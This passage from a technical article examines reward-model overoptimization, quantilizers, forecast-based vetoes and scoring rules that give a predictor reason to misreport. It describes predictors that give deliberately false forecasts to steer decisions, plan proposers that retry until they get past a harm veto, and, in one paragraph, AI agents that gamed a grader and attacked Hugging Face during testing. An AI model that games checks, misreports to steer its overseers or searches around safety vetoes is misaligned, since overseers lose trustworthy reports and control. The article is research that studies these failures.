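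The optimizer's curse alone doesn't explain the fall. If the errors and the true scores were independent and normally distributed, answers with higher reward-model scores would still be better on average. Gao and colleagues conclude that the errors must have some other form.

In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) had a language model with 3 billion parameters write up to 512 answers to each question and a reward model pick one. They found large drops in accuracy on questions with known answers. They then penalized atypical answers, which is a form of pessimism. They trained a small network to reproduce the reward model's internal representation of ordinary answers to GSM8K questions, and used the network's error on a new answer to set the penalty.

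| Accuracy of the selected answers | GSM8K (school mathematics) | MATH-500 (harder mathematics) | BigBench-Hard (varied reasoning) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model, at its best $n$ | 79.3% | 11.5% | 17.3% |
| Reward model, $n=512$ | 71.5% | 8.5% | 1.7% |
| Reward model with penalty, $n=512$ | 81.1% | 10.1% | 11.0% |
| Penalty alone, $n=512$ | 80.3% | 11.9% | 22.1% |

On the two test sets that the small network hadn't trained on, picking the most typical answer worked better than any method that used the reward model. The models in this test were small, so the drops may not be the same size in stronger ones.

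Khalaf and colleagues prove that, under fairly general conditions, the true score either moves in only one direction or reverses exactly once as selection gets stronger. It can reverse at a peak, or at a low point beyond which stronger selection helps. Their method for finding the best setting needs some answers with known true scores, since the reward model's scores keep rising past the peak.

With more training data, a reward model can support stronger selection, but the benefit grows slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, model answers whose true scores are independent and normal with standard deviation $\sigma$. The data contain $M$ comparisons between answers, and each answer suits a given question with probability $p$. If the KL divergence from the reference policy is at most $K$, the gain in true score is at most

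$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\;\ln(1+2pM)\}}$$

The limit from $K$ applies even with perfect forecasts. Best-of-$n$ sampling has a KL divergence of $\ln n-(n-1)/n$, or about 3.6 for $n=100$, which limits the gain to $2.69\sigma$. Picking the best of 100 answers by their true scores would gain $2.51\sigma$. The limit from $M$ arises because the data provide no information about answers that were never compared. Increasing $M$ from a thousand to a million raises this limit by only about 40%. Since the KL divergence of best-of-$n$ sampling grows roughly as $\ln n$, $n$ should grow at most in proportion to the number of comparisons.

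Aouad and colleagues tested the prediction on up to 300,000 comparisons, using a 70-billion-parameter model in place of human raters. For the smallest reward model, a curve in $\sqrt{\ln M}$ explained 99.2% of the variance in the highest true gain, while a straight line in $M$ explained 57.1%. A curve in $\ln M$ explained 99.0%, so the test is stronger evidence that the gain grows slowly with $M$ than that it grows as $\sqrt{\ln M}$.

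### Heavy-tailed errors

A KL penalty can fail completely when a few forecasts are wrong by enormous amounts. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding a value falls more slowly than any exponential as the value increases. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove that if the forecasts are heavy-tailed under the reference policy, there are policies that combine an arbitrarily high average forecast with an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the reference policy.

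The proof uses a policy that chooses actions with extreme forecasts slightly more often than the reference policy does. If a policy raises the frequency of some rare actions from $p$ to $r$ and otherwise follows the reference policy, its KL divergence from the reference policy is about $r\ln(r/p)$. Suppose forecasts exceed $t$ with probability $1/t^2$ under the reference policy. Raising the frequency of forecasts above 1,000 from one in a million to 1% adds at least about 10 to the average forecast, with a KL divergence of about 0.09. Raising the frequency of forecasts above a million to one in 100,000 adds as much, with a divergence of only about 0.00016. If forecasts instead exceeded $t$ with probability $e^{-t}$, raising the frequency of forecasts above 1,000 to 1% would require a divergence of about 10.

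If the extreme forecasts come from errors, the new policy's actual results are no better than the reference policy's. It behaves like the reference policy almost all the time, and in the remaining cases it takes actions whose forecasts are much too high.

Quantilizers and best-of-$n$ sampling still limit harm regardless of the size of the errors, but they can lose their benefit. Kwa and colleagues also study a rule that accepts a random action with a forecast above a threshold. If the errors are independent of true value and have a much heavier tail than true value does, the average true value of accepted actions falls back to that of the reference policy as the threshold rises. If the errors are independent and sufficiently light-tailed, and true value has no upper limit, the average true value of accepted actions instead rises without limit.

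The reward models that Kwa and colleagues tested mostly appeared light-tailed. The researchers also searched for text sequences with unusually high scores. A policy that used the highest-scoring sequence they found 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of about 13 and raise the average score by only about 0.02. They don't claim this settles the matter, because errors in practice are probably not independent of true value and future reward models may differ.

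Bounding the utility function prevents this particular failure. If every forecast lies between 0 and 1, penalized choice takes no action more than $e^\lambda$ times as often as the reference policy does. With $\lambda=4.6$, that bound is about 100, the same as for a top-1% quantilizer.

### Using forecasts as a veto

A system can also use forecasts only to block actions, as in the Scientist AI guardrail that the organization LawZero is developing. In Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, the system compares the forecast probability of a specified harm $H$ if it gives an answer with the probability if it withholds the answer. It withholds the answer when

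$$\ln\frac{P(H\mid\text{answer})}{1-P(H\mid\text{answer})}-\ln\frac{P(H\mid\text{withhold})}{1-P(H\mid\text{withhold})}>\theta$$

where people choose the threshold $\theta$. Comparing the two forecasts means that harm that would happen anyway doesn't count against the answer.

LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives the example of a user who asks whether certain steps would produce a deadly toxin. The predictor estimates a 55% chance that they would and a 30% chance of harm if the user gets that answer, so the system withholds the answer. If the chance of harm without the answer were 1%, the left side of the formula would be about 3.7.

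This formula responds to relative changes in small risks. Raising the chance of harm from one in a million to one in 100,000 gives 2.3, while raising it from 30% to 40% gives 0.44. With a threshold of 1, the system would block the first answer and allow the second, although the second adds far more expected harm. A designer who wants to limit total harm would also need an absolute limit.

Lu and Bengio (2026), in *AI Safety*, apply the veto to an AI agent's actions, such as installing a software patch. The predictor estimates whether the patch would fix the fault, interrupt an essential service or create a new weakness. The control software can then allow the action, block it, refer it to a person or request a revised plan.

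Asking for a revised plan after each veto can turn the veto back into a search. Suppose that 999 of every 1,000 plans a program proposes for some task are harmful, and that the veto blocks 99% of the harmful plans and none of the safe ones. If the program gets one attempt, it has about a 1% chance of carrying out a harmful plan. Of every 1,000 plans, about ten harmful ones and one safe one pass the veto. So if the program keeps proposing independent plans until one passes, it needs about 91 attempts on average, and the plan that passes is harmful 91% of the time.

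Retrying in this way is equivalent to a quantilizer that ranks plans by predicted safety, with $q$ equal to the share of plans that pass. The quantilizer's bound provides little protection because the reference policy is the program that proposes the plans, and nearly all of its plans are harmful. A stricter threshold reduces $q$ and may leave mainly plans whose harm the predictor badly underestimates. A program that learns from each refusal can find those plans much faster than one that proposes at random, just as planners find a world model's errors.

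Lu and Bengio describe an incident in July 2026 in which AI agents put great effort into passing a check. While OpenAI was testing them on cybersecurity tasks, the agents found a way to calculate the required answers without doing the tasks. They believed an automated grader would reject answers obtained this way, so they attacked the AI company Hugging Face, mainly to learn how the grader worked. The grader checked only whether the answer was correct.

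Limiting the number of attempts reduces the danger. In the example with 1,000 plans, the chance of carrying out a harmful plan within three attempts is at most 3%. After the third attempt, the system could refer the task to a person or do nothing. But the limit has to cover the whole task, since a program that can restart it gets new attempts. Even then, Bengio and colleagues' safety argument doesn't cover mistakes caused by too little data or computing power, and a program that proposes many plans may find those mistakes.

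### Lost performance, trust and repetition

The limit that makes rare disasters unlikely also makes rare successes unlikely. If the reference policy proposes an excellent plan once in a billion attempts, a top-1% quantilizer chooses it at most once in ten million. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* argues that a quantilizer is more dangerous than the reference policy to the extent that it is more powerful. This is true in the worst case, where the harmful plans have the highest forecasts. If harm is unrelated to the forecasts, the quantilizer causes no more harm on average than the reference policy and still chooses plans with higher forecasts.

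The same essay objects to the amount of computation required. A simple approximation draws about $1/q$ actions for each decision and takes the best, so choosing from the top one-millionth requires about a million forecasts. Training a model to behave like a quantilizer could avoid this computation, but a participant in a discussion on Forethought's newsletter says that how to do so is an open problem.

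Every guarantee also depends on the reference policy. If experienced operators cause a serious accident in one decision out of 1,000, the bound for a top-1% quantilizer allows one in ten. A model that imitates the operators adds its own mistakes, which the quantilizer can also make up to 100 times as likely. A narrower reference policy may be safer, but it excludes useful actions. Carey restates Taylor's proof that the possible hidden loss has no limit if a rule ever takes an action the reference policy never takes. The cross-entropy method can take such actions when its search moves outside the recorded ones.

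Repeated choices weaken the protection further, and MIRI notes that ordinary quantilizers do badly in repeated games. If the one-in-a-million disaster is available in each of 10,000 separate decisions, the reference policy has about a 1% chance of causing it at least once. For a top-1% quantilizer that always ranks the disaster first, the chance is about 63%.

Quantilizing each step separately can make a multi-step disaster much more likely than quantilizing the whole plan. Suppose the disaster requires six particular actions in a row, each of which the reference policy takes 10% of the time. The reference policy completes the sequence once in a million attempts. A top-10% quantilizer that chooses each step separately will complete it every time if the predictor ranks the required action first at each step. The same quantilizer applied once to the whole plan will complete it at most once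 in 100,000 attempts.

The developer could limit the total risk by making each choice less selective. But to keep any sequence of 100 decisions from becoming more than 100 times as likely as under the reference policy, the quantilizer would have to choose from at least the top 95.5% of actions at every decision. It would then behave almost exactly like the reference policy.

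## What an accuracy score rewards when the forecast decides the action

Noise, missing data and search make forecasts wrong by accident. A forecaster rewarded by an accuracy score can also have a reason to give a wrong forecast on purpose. Under the argmax rule, its forecasts determine which action the decision maker takes, and therefore which forecast is scored.

Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm gave a simple example in *Decision Rules and Decision Markets* (2010). Action A succeeds 50% of the time and action B 25% of the time. The forecaster knows both figures, but the decision maker doesn't. The decision maker takes the action with the higher forecast chance of success, sees whether it succeeds, and scores only the forecast for that action.

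Hudson works through the example with the log score, and Boeken and colleagues use the Brier score.

| Forecast for A | Forecast for B | Action taken | Expected log score | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 (true) | 0.25 (true) | A | −0.693 | −0.25 |
| 0.20 (false) | 0.25 (true) | B | −0.562 | −0.1875 |

The honest report gives success and failure a probability of 0.5 each, so its log score is always ln 0.5, or −0.693. The false report has an expected log score of 0.25 ln 0.25 + 0.75 ln 0.75, or −0.562. On both scores, the forecaster does better by claiming that A succeeds only 20% of the time. The decision maker then takes B and succeeds half as often. This is called steering, which means shaping forecasts so that the decision maker picks an action that gives the forecaster a better expected score.

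### Predictable outcomes score higher

The forecaster gains because the expected Brier score depends on the outcome's uncertainty as well as the forecast's error. For an action $a$ with forecast $f_a$ and true chance of success $p_a$, the error is $(f_a-p_a)^2$ and the uncertainty is $p_a(1-p_a)$. Steering the decision maker to a more predictable action reduces the uncertainty. In the example, an honest forecast has no error for either action, but the uncertainty is 0.25 for A and 0.1875 for B. The forecaster gains the difference of 0.0625 by steering.

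The log score splits the same way. Its error part is the KL divergence between the true distribution and the forecast, and its uncertainty part is the entropy, $-\sum_y p(y)\ln p(y)$. An honest forecaster's expected score depends only on the uncertainty part.

| True chance of success | Expected Brier score if honest | Expected log score if honest |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | −0.25 | −0.693 |
| 25% or 75% | −0.1875 | −0.562 |
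| 10% or 90% | −0.09 | −0.325 |
| 1% or 99% | −0.0099 | −0.056 |

Under an accuracy score, a forecaster can score as well on an action that almost always fails as on one that almost always succeeds. In *Decision Scoring Rules*, Oesterheld and Conitzer give an example in which the best action leads to one of $m$ equally likely outcomes, while another action is certain to lead to a bad outcome. On their version of the Brier score, where a perfect forecast scores 1, an honest forecast scores only $1/m$ for the best action and 1 for the bad one. Hudson repeats an extreme version of this worry from Evan Hubinger and colleagues, that a dead person is much more predictable than a living one.

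The fruit grower would have this problem on an ordinary frosty night. With honest forecasts, the expected log score is −1.03 for doing nothing, −0.80 for sprinklers and −0.38 for heaters. The forecaster therefore scores best if the grower lights heaters, but sprinklers have the higher expected utility, at 77 against 74.8. The forecaster can change the grower's choice by reporting chances of 0.65, 0.20 and 0.15 for the sprinklers instead of 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10, which lowers their apparent expected utility to 72. The grower then loses an average of $2,200 a night compared with using sprinklers, and the score doesn't measure that loss.

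Sometimes the forecaster and the decision maker want the same action. If A succeeds 90% of the time and B 60%, A is both better and more predictable, so the forecaster has no reason to steer. With two actions and a yes-or-no outcome, the difference between their uncertainties is

$$p_A(1-p_A)-p_B(1-p_B)=(p_A-p_B)(1-p_A-p_B)$$

If A is the better action, the forecaster therefore gets a better expected score if B is chosen exactly when the two chances of success add up to less than 1. A drug company choosing between compounds with a 10% and a 5% chance of working would have this conflict with its forecaster, whose expected Brier score would be −0.09 for the better compound and −0.0475 for the worse one.

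### Why the false forecast goes unpunished

In the original example, the forecaster could also try to get B chosen by overstating the forecast for B. If the forecast for A stays at 0.50, the forecast for B has to be higher, say 0.51. The decision maker then takes B and scores the false forecast, so the expected Brier score is −0.255, slightly worse than the forecaster would get by forecasting honestly. Understating A leads to the same choice without a penalty for the false forecast, because the decision maker doesn't take A and so never scores that forecast.

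Overstating a forecast can score better than honesty, even with the penalty for overstating. If A succeeds 40% of the time and B 10%, honest forecasts score −0.24 on average, and raising B's forecast to 0.41 scores about −0.19. Understating A so that B is chosen scores −0.09, so a forecaster maximizing its score would do that instead.

This kind of steering produces forecasts that are observationally correct but not counterfactually correct. An auditor will find that B succeeds 25% of the time, as forecast. Checking decision calibration only on the actions the decision maker took would not reveal the problem either.

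In a decision market, an expert can have a reason to steer the decision even when the actions are equally predictable, because the market pays for improvements on its current forecast. Chen and colleagues describe a manager who will hire one of two developers. The market gives developer A a 60% chance of finishing on time and developer B an 80% chance. An expert believes the true chances are 70% for A and 80% for B. If the expert corrects only A's forecast, the manager hires B and the expert earns nothing. If the expert also pushes B's forecast below 70%, the manager hires A and the expert earns money for correcting A's forecast.

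### The impossibility result

Othman and Sandholm proved that choosing a different accuracy score can't solve the problem when there is one forecaster, the decision maker always takes the action whose forecast looks best, and the score is symmetric. A symmetric score, such as the Brier or log score, stays the same when actions or outcomes are renamed. Under these conditions, no score can simultaneously ensure that the decision maker takes the best action, that the forecaster does strictly worse by misreporting that action, and that misreporting the other actions brings no gain.

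A symmetric score can fail to favor the better action. Suppose that A succeeds 75% of the time and B 25%. Swapping the names "success" and "failure" turns A's odds into B's, so an honest forecast has the same expected score for either action. The score therefore gives the forecaster no incentive to steer the decision maker toward A. If A's chance of success is only 60%, the expected Brier and log scores are both better for B.

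Boeken and colleagues prove a broader theorem that covers other ways of acting on a forecast. Under some of these, a forecaster may even misreport the chance of success for the action that the decision maker will take. For example, a hospital's current procedure succeeds half the time and a new one succeeds 90% of the time, but the hospital will switch only if the forecast for the new procedure is at least 95%. With an honest forecast, the hospital keeps the current procedure, and the forecaster's expected Brier score is −0.25. Reporting 95% makes the hospital switch and raises the expected score to −0.0925. This slightly false forecast also benefits the patients, so an accurate forecast and a good decision are separate goals.

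The theorem shows that, under a mild condition, no ordinary score makes even an observationally correct forecast optimal for every way of acting on it. This holds even if the decision maker always gives every action some chance of being chosen and the forecast affects the outcome only through the action. Making forecasts conditional therefore ensures that a correct answer exists, but it doesn't ensure that the forecaster scores best by reporting it.

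*The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma* (2026) groups these results with other cases in which a forecaster's report receives a score and also affects something else the forecaster cares about. One example is a forecasting contest with a single prize, which gives entrants a reason to exaggerate. The paper adds the case of an AI agent whose stated confidence determines whether it may act on its own. The agent receives a score on every task, but it also has a stake in getting approval.

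### Four ways around the result

One way is for the decision maker to choose partly at random. Chen and colleagues require every action to have some chance of selection, and they divide the score by the probability of the action that the decision maker takes. If $d_a$ is that probability and $\bar S(f_a,p_a)$ is the expected score for action $a$, the forecaster's total expected score is

$$\sum_a d_a\,\frac{\bar S(f_a,p_a)}{d_a}=\sum_a \bar S(f_a,p_a)$$

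Dividing the score by the probability of the action taken cancels that probability in the expected score, so the forecaster can't gain by changing it. Suppose the decision maker takes the action with the higher forecast 95% of the time and the other one 5% of the time. Without the division, the forecaster in the original example still gains by understating A, which raises the expected Brier score from −0.247 to −0.195. With the division, understating A lowers the expected score from −0.4375 to −0.5275.

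This method elicits a full and honest distribution for every action, and it also works in a market with many experts. But the decision maker must sometimes take actions that look bad, including disastrous ones. Rare actions also require very large payments. If the score can cost up to $1,000 before it is divided by the action's probability, and the decision maker can afford $100,000, every action must have at least a 1% chance of being chosen. With ten actions, the decision maker then takes something other than the best-looking one at least 9% of the time. Chen and colleagues show that the worst-case cost grows without limit as the smallest probability approaches zero. Hudson adds that people often can't commit to taking a terrible action and may not know the exact probabilities of their choices.

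A decision maker who wants to take the best action every time can instead reward the forecaster according to the utility of the outcome. If a success scores 1 and a failure scores 0, an honest forecaster in the original example averages 0.5, and one that steers the decision averages 0.25. The score is no longer symmetric, because it distinguishes good outcomes from bad ones. Developers can build training losses on the same idea. But this score doesn't depend on the accuracy of the forecasts. Reporting 0.9 for A and 0.1 for B leads to the same choice, and so the same score, as reporting the true probabilities.

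Oesterheld and Conitzer show how to get the chosen action's expected utility as well, by selling the forecaster shares in the result at a rising price. Suppose a forecaster who reports an expected utility of $\mu$ receives $\mu$ shares for a total price of $\mu^2/2$. If the true expected utility is $m$, the expected profit is

$$\mu m-\frac{\mu^2}{2}$$

This is highest when $\mu=m$, where it equals $m^2/2$. If utilities are never negative, the forecaster has an incentive to report $m$ truthfully and to get the decision maker to take the action with the highest $m$. In the example, the maximum is 0.125 for A and about 0.031 for B.

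They also prove that, in general, giving one forecaster a strict incentive to be honest about anything else in the outcome distribution creates a bad incentive for the recommendation. For instance, a forecaster could report the sprinklers' chances of no damage, some damage and total loss as 82%, 0% and 18% instead of 70%, 20% and 10%. The expected utility and the payment would stay the same, even though the stated risk of losing the crop would nearly double.

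Boeken and colleagues avoid this limit by assuming that the decision maker knows a minimum difference between the actions' expected utilities. The decision maker can then reward the forecaster mainly according to the utility achieved and add an accuracy score too small to make a worse action attractive. This gives the forecaster a strict incentive to report the chosen action's full distribution. But if two actions' expected utilities are closer than assumed, the accuracy score can again give the forecaster a reason to steer the decision. All versions of this method also require the decision maker to measure utility. Hudson notes that this is generally difficult and can fail if the outcome changes what the decision maker wants or their ability to report it honestly.

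The forecaster's gain from steering comes from the uncertainty part of the score, so another approach is to estimate that part and remove it. Boeken and colleagues call the remaining error the performative divergence. Suppose the decision maker takes an action $n$ times under the same forecast $f$, and a share $\hat p$ of the attempts succeed. For the Brier score, an estimate of the squared error that is right on average is

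$$(\hat p-f)^2-\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n-1}$$

With six successes in ten attempts and a forecast of 0.5, the estimate is 0.010 − 0.027, or −0.017. A single estimate can be negative, but repeated estimates average to the true squared error. A forecaster who tries to minimize this estimate has a strict incentive to report the truth about the action the decision maker takes, without needing a utility function or random choices.

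The formula requires at least two outcomes for each action it scores, so it can't grade a forecast for a single, unrepeatable decision. It also makes the forecaster indifferent to the choice of action. In the original example, the expected error is zero whether the forecaster gives an honest forecast for A or steers the decision maker to B with a false forecast for A and an honest one for B.

Competition between forecasters removes the uncertainty without having to estimate it. Hudson scores each forecaster by the difference between their own accuracy score and the average of the others'. With two forecasters and the Brier score, the first one's expected score is

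$$(f_{2,a}-p_a)^2-(f_{1,a}-p_a)^2$$

The term $p_a(1-p_a)$ is the same for both forecasters and cancels. Their scores add up to zero, so an outcome that is easier to predict can't benefit both. If the forecasters disagree about an action, the decision maker believes the more favorable forecast.

Hudson, who also trained small models with this kind of score, proves that the decision maker then takes the best action and gets honest forecasts for it. The proof considers an equilibrium, where neither forecaster can gain by changing only their own report. With two forecasters, each must expect a score of zero, because either can get zero by copying the other. If one of them makes some action look better than the best action really is, the decision maker takes an overrated action. A forecaster can then earn a positive score by telling the truth about that action while the other's report keeps it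 in first place. If one forecaster instead underrates the best action, the other can earn a positive score by reporting its true value, which makes the decision maker take it. Neither case can therefore be an equilibrium.

In the original example, suppose both forecasters forecast 0.20 for A and 0.25 for B. The decision maker chooses B, and each forecaster scores zero. If one forecaster changes its forecast for A to 0.50, the decision maker chooses A, and that forecaster's expected score is 0.09. Hudson also proves that any symmetric score that achieves this result must be zero-sum.

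The theorem assumes that all the forecasters know the true probabilities. If one knows more than the others, it can again have a reason to steer the decision. Suppose A succeeds 50% of the time and B 45%, but the second forecaster wrongly believes that B succeeds only 20% of the time. If the first forecaster reports 51% for B, the decision maker takes B, and the first forecaster expects a score of 0.25² − 0.06², or about 0.059. If it reported honestly, the decision maker would take A and it would score zero. A decision maker with two forecasters could instead have one recommend an action and reward it according to the resulting utility, and reward the other for accurately forecasting what that action will do. This works even if the forecasters know different things, but it requires a measure of utility.

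Describing the actions too loosely can also let forecasters influence the result. Hudson's example is a professor who asks for forecasts about several restaurants without saying what they would order at each. A forecast of a disappointing meal might lead them to order something cheap. More precise descriptions reduce this influence but create many more actions. Hudson shows that the decision maker can find the best action by repeatedly splitting the set in half and using the forecasts to choose a half, which takes about 20 comparisons for a million actions.

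### Honesty about actions not taken

An accuracy score can't give a single forecaster a strict reason to be honest about an action that the decision maker will certainly not take. Chen and colleagues prove this by considering two experts who disagree only about such an action. Any given report has the same expected score whichever expert makes it, so the score can't make each expert strictly prefer their own honest report.

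| Method | Does the decision maker take the best action? | Is honesty about the other actions best for the forecaster? |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy score with the argmax rule | Not always | No, lying can pay |
| Random choice with the score divided by probability | Usually | Yes, strictly, for every action |
| Payment in utility | Yes | Lying pays the same if the choice stays the same |
| Estimated divergence | Not always | Lying pays the same |
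| Zero-sum competition with shared knowledge | Yes | Lying never pays more, and large lies can lose |

Zero-sum competition limits how wrong a forecast for an untaken action can be. Suppose the decision maker would take action A over action B. If one forecaster is far off about B, the other can claim that B is slightly better than A, get the decision maker to take it, and win by being less wrong. With the Brier score and a yes-or-no outcome, a forecast for B in equilibrium can be off by no more than the difference between A's and B's true chances of success. If A succeeds 50% of the time, the error is at most 5 percentage points when B succeeds 45% of the time, and at most 40 when B succeeds 10% of the time. The forecasts are therefore most reliable for untaken actions that are nearly as good as the one taken.

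A decision maker who wants strict honesty about more actions can combine the competition with some random choice. Hudson proves that, under certain conditions on the random choice, the forecasters must be honest about every action that has some chance of being chosen. The decision maker can leave out disastrous actions and doesn't have to divide the scores by small probabilities.

Hudson also describes a rule that secures strict honesty about every action without randomizing. If the forecasters disagree about any action, the decision maker takes one of the disputed actions, and otherwise takes the one that looks best. In theory the forecasters always agree, so the decision maker always takes the best action. In practice, small differences between their forecasts would make the choice essentially random, and the decision maker could take a disastrous action just because the forecasters disagreed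 slightly about how bad it was.

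## Whether trained predictors learn to steer decisions

A score that rewards steering affects a predictor only if training adjusts the predictor to earn that reward. Many predictors learn from records of past events, which their forecasts can't change. Whether a predictor learns to steer therefore depends on where its training data come from and what the training optimizes.

### Three ways to train the same predictor

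Let $f_a$ be the forecast chance of success for action $a$, $p_a$ the true chance, and $d_a$ the probability that the decision maker takes $a$, which depends on all the forecasts. The predictor's expected score is $\sum_a d_a\,\bar S(f_a,p_a)$. Raising the forecast for one action $b$ changes it at the rate

$$d_b\,\frac{\partial \bar S(f_b,p_b)}{\partial f_b}\;+\;\sum_a\frac{\partial d_a}{\partial f_b}\,\bar S(f_a,p_a)$$

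The first term rewards accuracy about $b$, in proportion to how often the decision maker takes $b$. The second term rewards moving the decision toward actions that score better, so any pressure to steer comes from this term.

When a predictor is trained on a fixed set of past data, the steering term disappears and the share of records that show action $b$ replaces $d_b$. Training then pushes the forecast for every recorded action toward the truth, even if the decision maker will never take that action again, but it does not directly correct the forecast for an action with no records.

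Retraining on the outcomes of the system's own decisions rewards the predictor for accuracy but not for steering those decisions, because each round treats the outcomes as fixed data. Under the argmax rule, training doesn't push the forecast for an untaken action up or down. An old error in that forecast can persist, as in a lock-in, but training doesn't reward the predictor for creating such an error.

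Optimizing the score through the decision uses both terms. Suppose again that A succeeds 50% of the time and B 25%, and that the predictor forecasts 0.20 for A and 0.25 for B. A softmax decision maker with $\lambda=10$ takes A 38% of the time. The table shows how fast the expected Brier score improves as the forecast for A rises, so a positive number means that training corrects the error.

| Training | Pressure on the forecast for A |
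|---|---|
| Fixed records, half of them showing A | +0.30 |
| Retraining on the system's own decisions, softmax choice | +0.23 |
| Retraining on the system's own decisions, argmax rule | 0 |
| Optimizing the score through the softmax choice | 0.23 − 0.36 = −0.13 |

Only the last kind of training makes the false forecast worse. Its steering term lowers A's forecast even when training starts from honest forecasts, which lead the decision maker to take A 92% of the time. If training follows the gradient to the end, the forecast for A falls to zero and the decision maker takes B 96% of the time. The expected Brier score improves from −0.245 to −0.204, while the success rate falls from 48% to 26%.

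With a strict argmax rule, a small change in a forecast almost never changes the choice, so a gradient through the decision would usually be zero. Training methods that compare the scores of whole forecasts could still find forecasts that score better by steering the choice.

The online essay *Predictors as Agents* claimed that retraining alone would produce something like steering. It describes a system that predicts what a camera in an AI lab will record, while the lab's researchers read the predictions and react to them. Several predictions might each come true if announced, and the essay argued that the system would settle on the one that let it score best. Its author later retracted this claim. If the model gives 70% to future A and 30% to future B, and these become the frequencies in its data, further training keeps them at 70% and 30%. The model may get better at predicting the details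 of B, but that doesn't make B more frequent. The retraction is right about retraining, but it wouldn't apply if the developer optimized the score by taking into account how predictions affect the decision, or kept whichever model scored best.

### Hudson's experiments

Hudson trained small models on a score that rewards steering. A randomly generated neural network sets the true probabilities of eight outcomes for each of eight actions, given eight numbers that describe the situation. The decision maker has a random utility function and chooses by softmax. The predictor is trained on the log score, and the gradient includes the effect of its forecasts on the choice.

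Without any countermeasure, the predictor's forecasts for the actions the decision maker took became more accurate than those of predictors trained with a zero-sum score. Its average accuracy across all eight actions, weighted equally, rose at first and then fell sharply. Once the two measures of accuracy diverged, the decision maker's utility levelled off.

Hudson explains that the effect compounds during training. The worse the forecast for an action, the more the predictor's score improves if the decision maker avoids that action, and the less it improves from a correction that would make the decision maker more likely to choose it. In the two-action example above, the steering term for A is −0.04 when the forecasts are honest and −0.36 when the forecast for A has fallen to 0.20.

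Hudson tested two versions of zero-sum training. The exact version scores the predictor against a frozen copy of itself with identical forecasts $f'_a=f_a$. The steering term becomes

$$\sum_a\frac{\partial d_a}{\partial f_b}\big[\bar S(f_a,p_a)-\bar S(f'_a,p_a)\big]=0$$

and only the accuracy term is left, as in retraining. The other version uses dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network, to get two different forecasts from one model. It then trains each forecast against the other. Under both versions, both measures of accuracy improved and the decision maker's utility kept rising.

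A second experiment began with a predictor that had already learned to steer decisions. Exact zero-sum training did about as well as removing the gradient through the decision, as expected from the formula. The dropout version reduced steering faster and reached higher accuracy and utility. Hudson speculates that dropout led the decision maker to take a wider range of actions during training. A developer who can remove the gradient may therefore gain little from exact zero-sum training, but the dropout version could help repair a predictor that already steers.

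The results changed little when Hudson used the Brier score, more than two forecasts, or another way of combining them. Training the model on historical data first also made little difference, which suggests that honest early training gives limited protection if later training rewards steering.

Hudson built this toy setting to produce steering, and ran the gradient through the decision because that was the simplest way to do it. The experiments show that a predictor can learn to steer when training rewards steering, but they don't show how often ordinary training would teach a predictor to steer.

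### Steering without a gradient through the decision

Hudson lists four ways steering could still arise. A predictor might search possible forecasts for one with a high expected score, or developers might select among predictors. A predictor trained on past data might generalize badly once its forecasts have influence. Finally, powerful models might come from a training method that doesn't use gradients.

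A predictor would steer decisions most directly if developers built it to search over forecasts. It would generate several sets of forecasts, estimate how each would affect the decision, and release the set with the best expected score. That set would include the false forecast for A, even if the underlying model had learned only from old records. Developers can choose not to build such a search, but they would find it harder to rule out one that the model learned during training.

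Selecting among predictors can favor one that steers decisions even if none of them plans to. Suppose a company tries two predictors on separate sets of 20 decisions. The first forecasts both actions correctly, so the company takes A each time and the predictor's Brier score is always −0.25. The second understates A's chance of success, so the company takes B each time. The second predictor gets the better average score if B succeeds seven times or fewer, which happens about 90% of the time. A company that keeps the predictor with the better track record will therefore probably keep the one that understates A. Testing both predictors on the same fixed records would avoid this if the records include enough cases of A.

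Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, studied this kind of selection in small experiments. They used population-based training, which trains several models in parallel, regularly replaces the worst 20% with copies of models from the best 20%, and randomly changes the settings that control learning.

In the first test, a model predicts two random numbers that both average zero, so its best forecast for each is zero. But if its second forecast exceeds 0.5, the first number will be zero at the next step. Raising the second forecast from zero to just above 0.5 adds 0.25 to its expected squared error, but it makes the next value of the first number perfectly predictable. Ordinary gradient training almost never produced models that raised the second forecast this way, while population-based training with large populations often did. More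 frequent selection also made this behavior more common.

The researchers' second test adapts the prisoner's dilemma so that an agent plays against its own previous move. Defecting adds 0.5 to the current reward but lowers the next one by 1. They trained the agent only for its current reward, so it should defect. It defected under the basic algorithm but often learned to cooperate under population-based training.

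One result in this test also suggests a risk in retraining. Q-learning, a standard algorithm, estimates the average reward of each action from the agent's own experience. In three of five runs, agents trained this way kept cooperating 80–90% of the time, even with no selection among models and no reward for future effects. An agent that usually repeats its moves mostly sees the rewards of cooperating after it has just cooperated, which makes cooperation look better than it is. Confounding in a system's own data can therefore produce behavior that looks like planning ahead.

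Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news service whose recommender predicts what users will click. By design, showing users an article raises their interest in its topic, and users who dislike what they see come back less often. Population-based training improved accuracy faster than ordinary training, but it also changed users' interests and the mix of users faster. Above 60% accuracy, population-based training caused more change than ordinary training did at the same accuracy.

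Rotating the models through separate copies of the environment, so that each model's influence benefited the next one, mostly removed the effect in the first two tests but didn't work well in the news simulation. The study is evidence that selection can reward influence over later data, but it is only indirect evidence about steering decisions, because none of these models gave conditional forecasts to a decision maker.

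Whether other training methods reward steering depends on which outcomes they score. An evolutionary method that scores forecasts on old records does not reward steering. Reinforcement learning that scores a predictor on the results of live decisions does, and it can teach steering even with an argmax rule because it doesn't need a gradient through the choice. Similarly, when Krueger and colleagues replaced population-based training with a reinforcement learning algorithm, cooperation appeared only if the algorithm added up rewards over more than one step.

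### Could a predictor trained on past data become goal-directed?

Past data may not determine how a predictor behaves once people act on its forecasts. *Underspecification of Oracle AI* notes that different policies can minimize the loss on the same historical data and then generalize differently. For example, one predictor might always report its best estimate, while another might report whichever forecast it expects to score best. Their forecasts would be identical on records that neither can influence, so a developer couldn't tell from a low error on past data which of the two they had trained.

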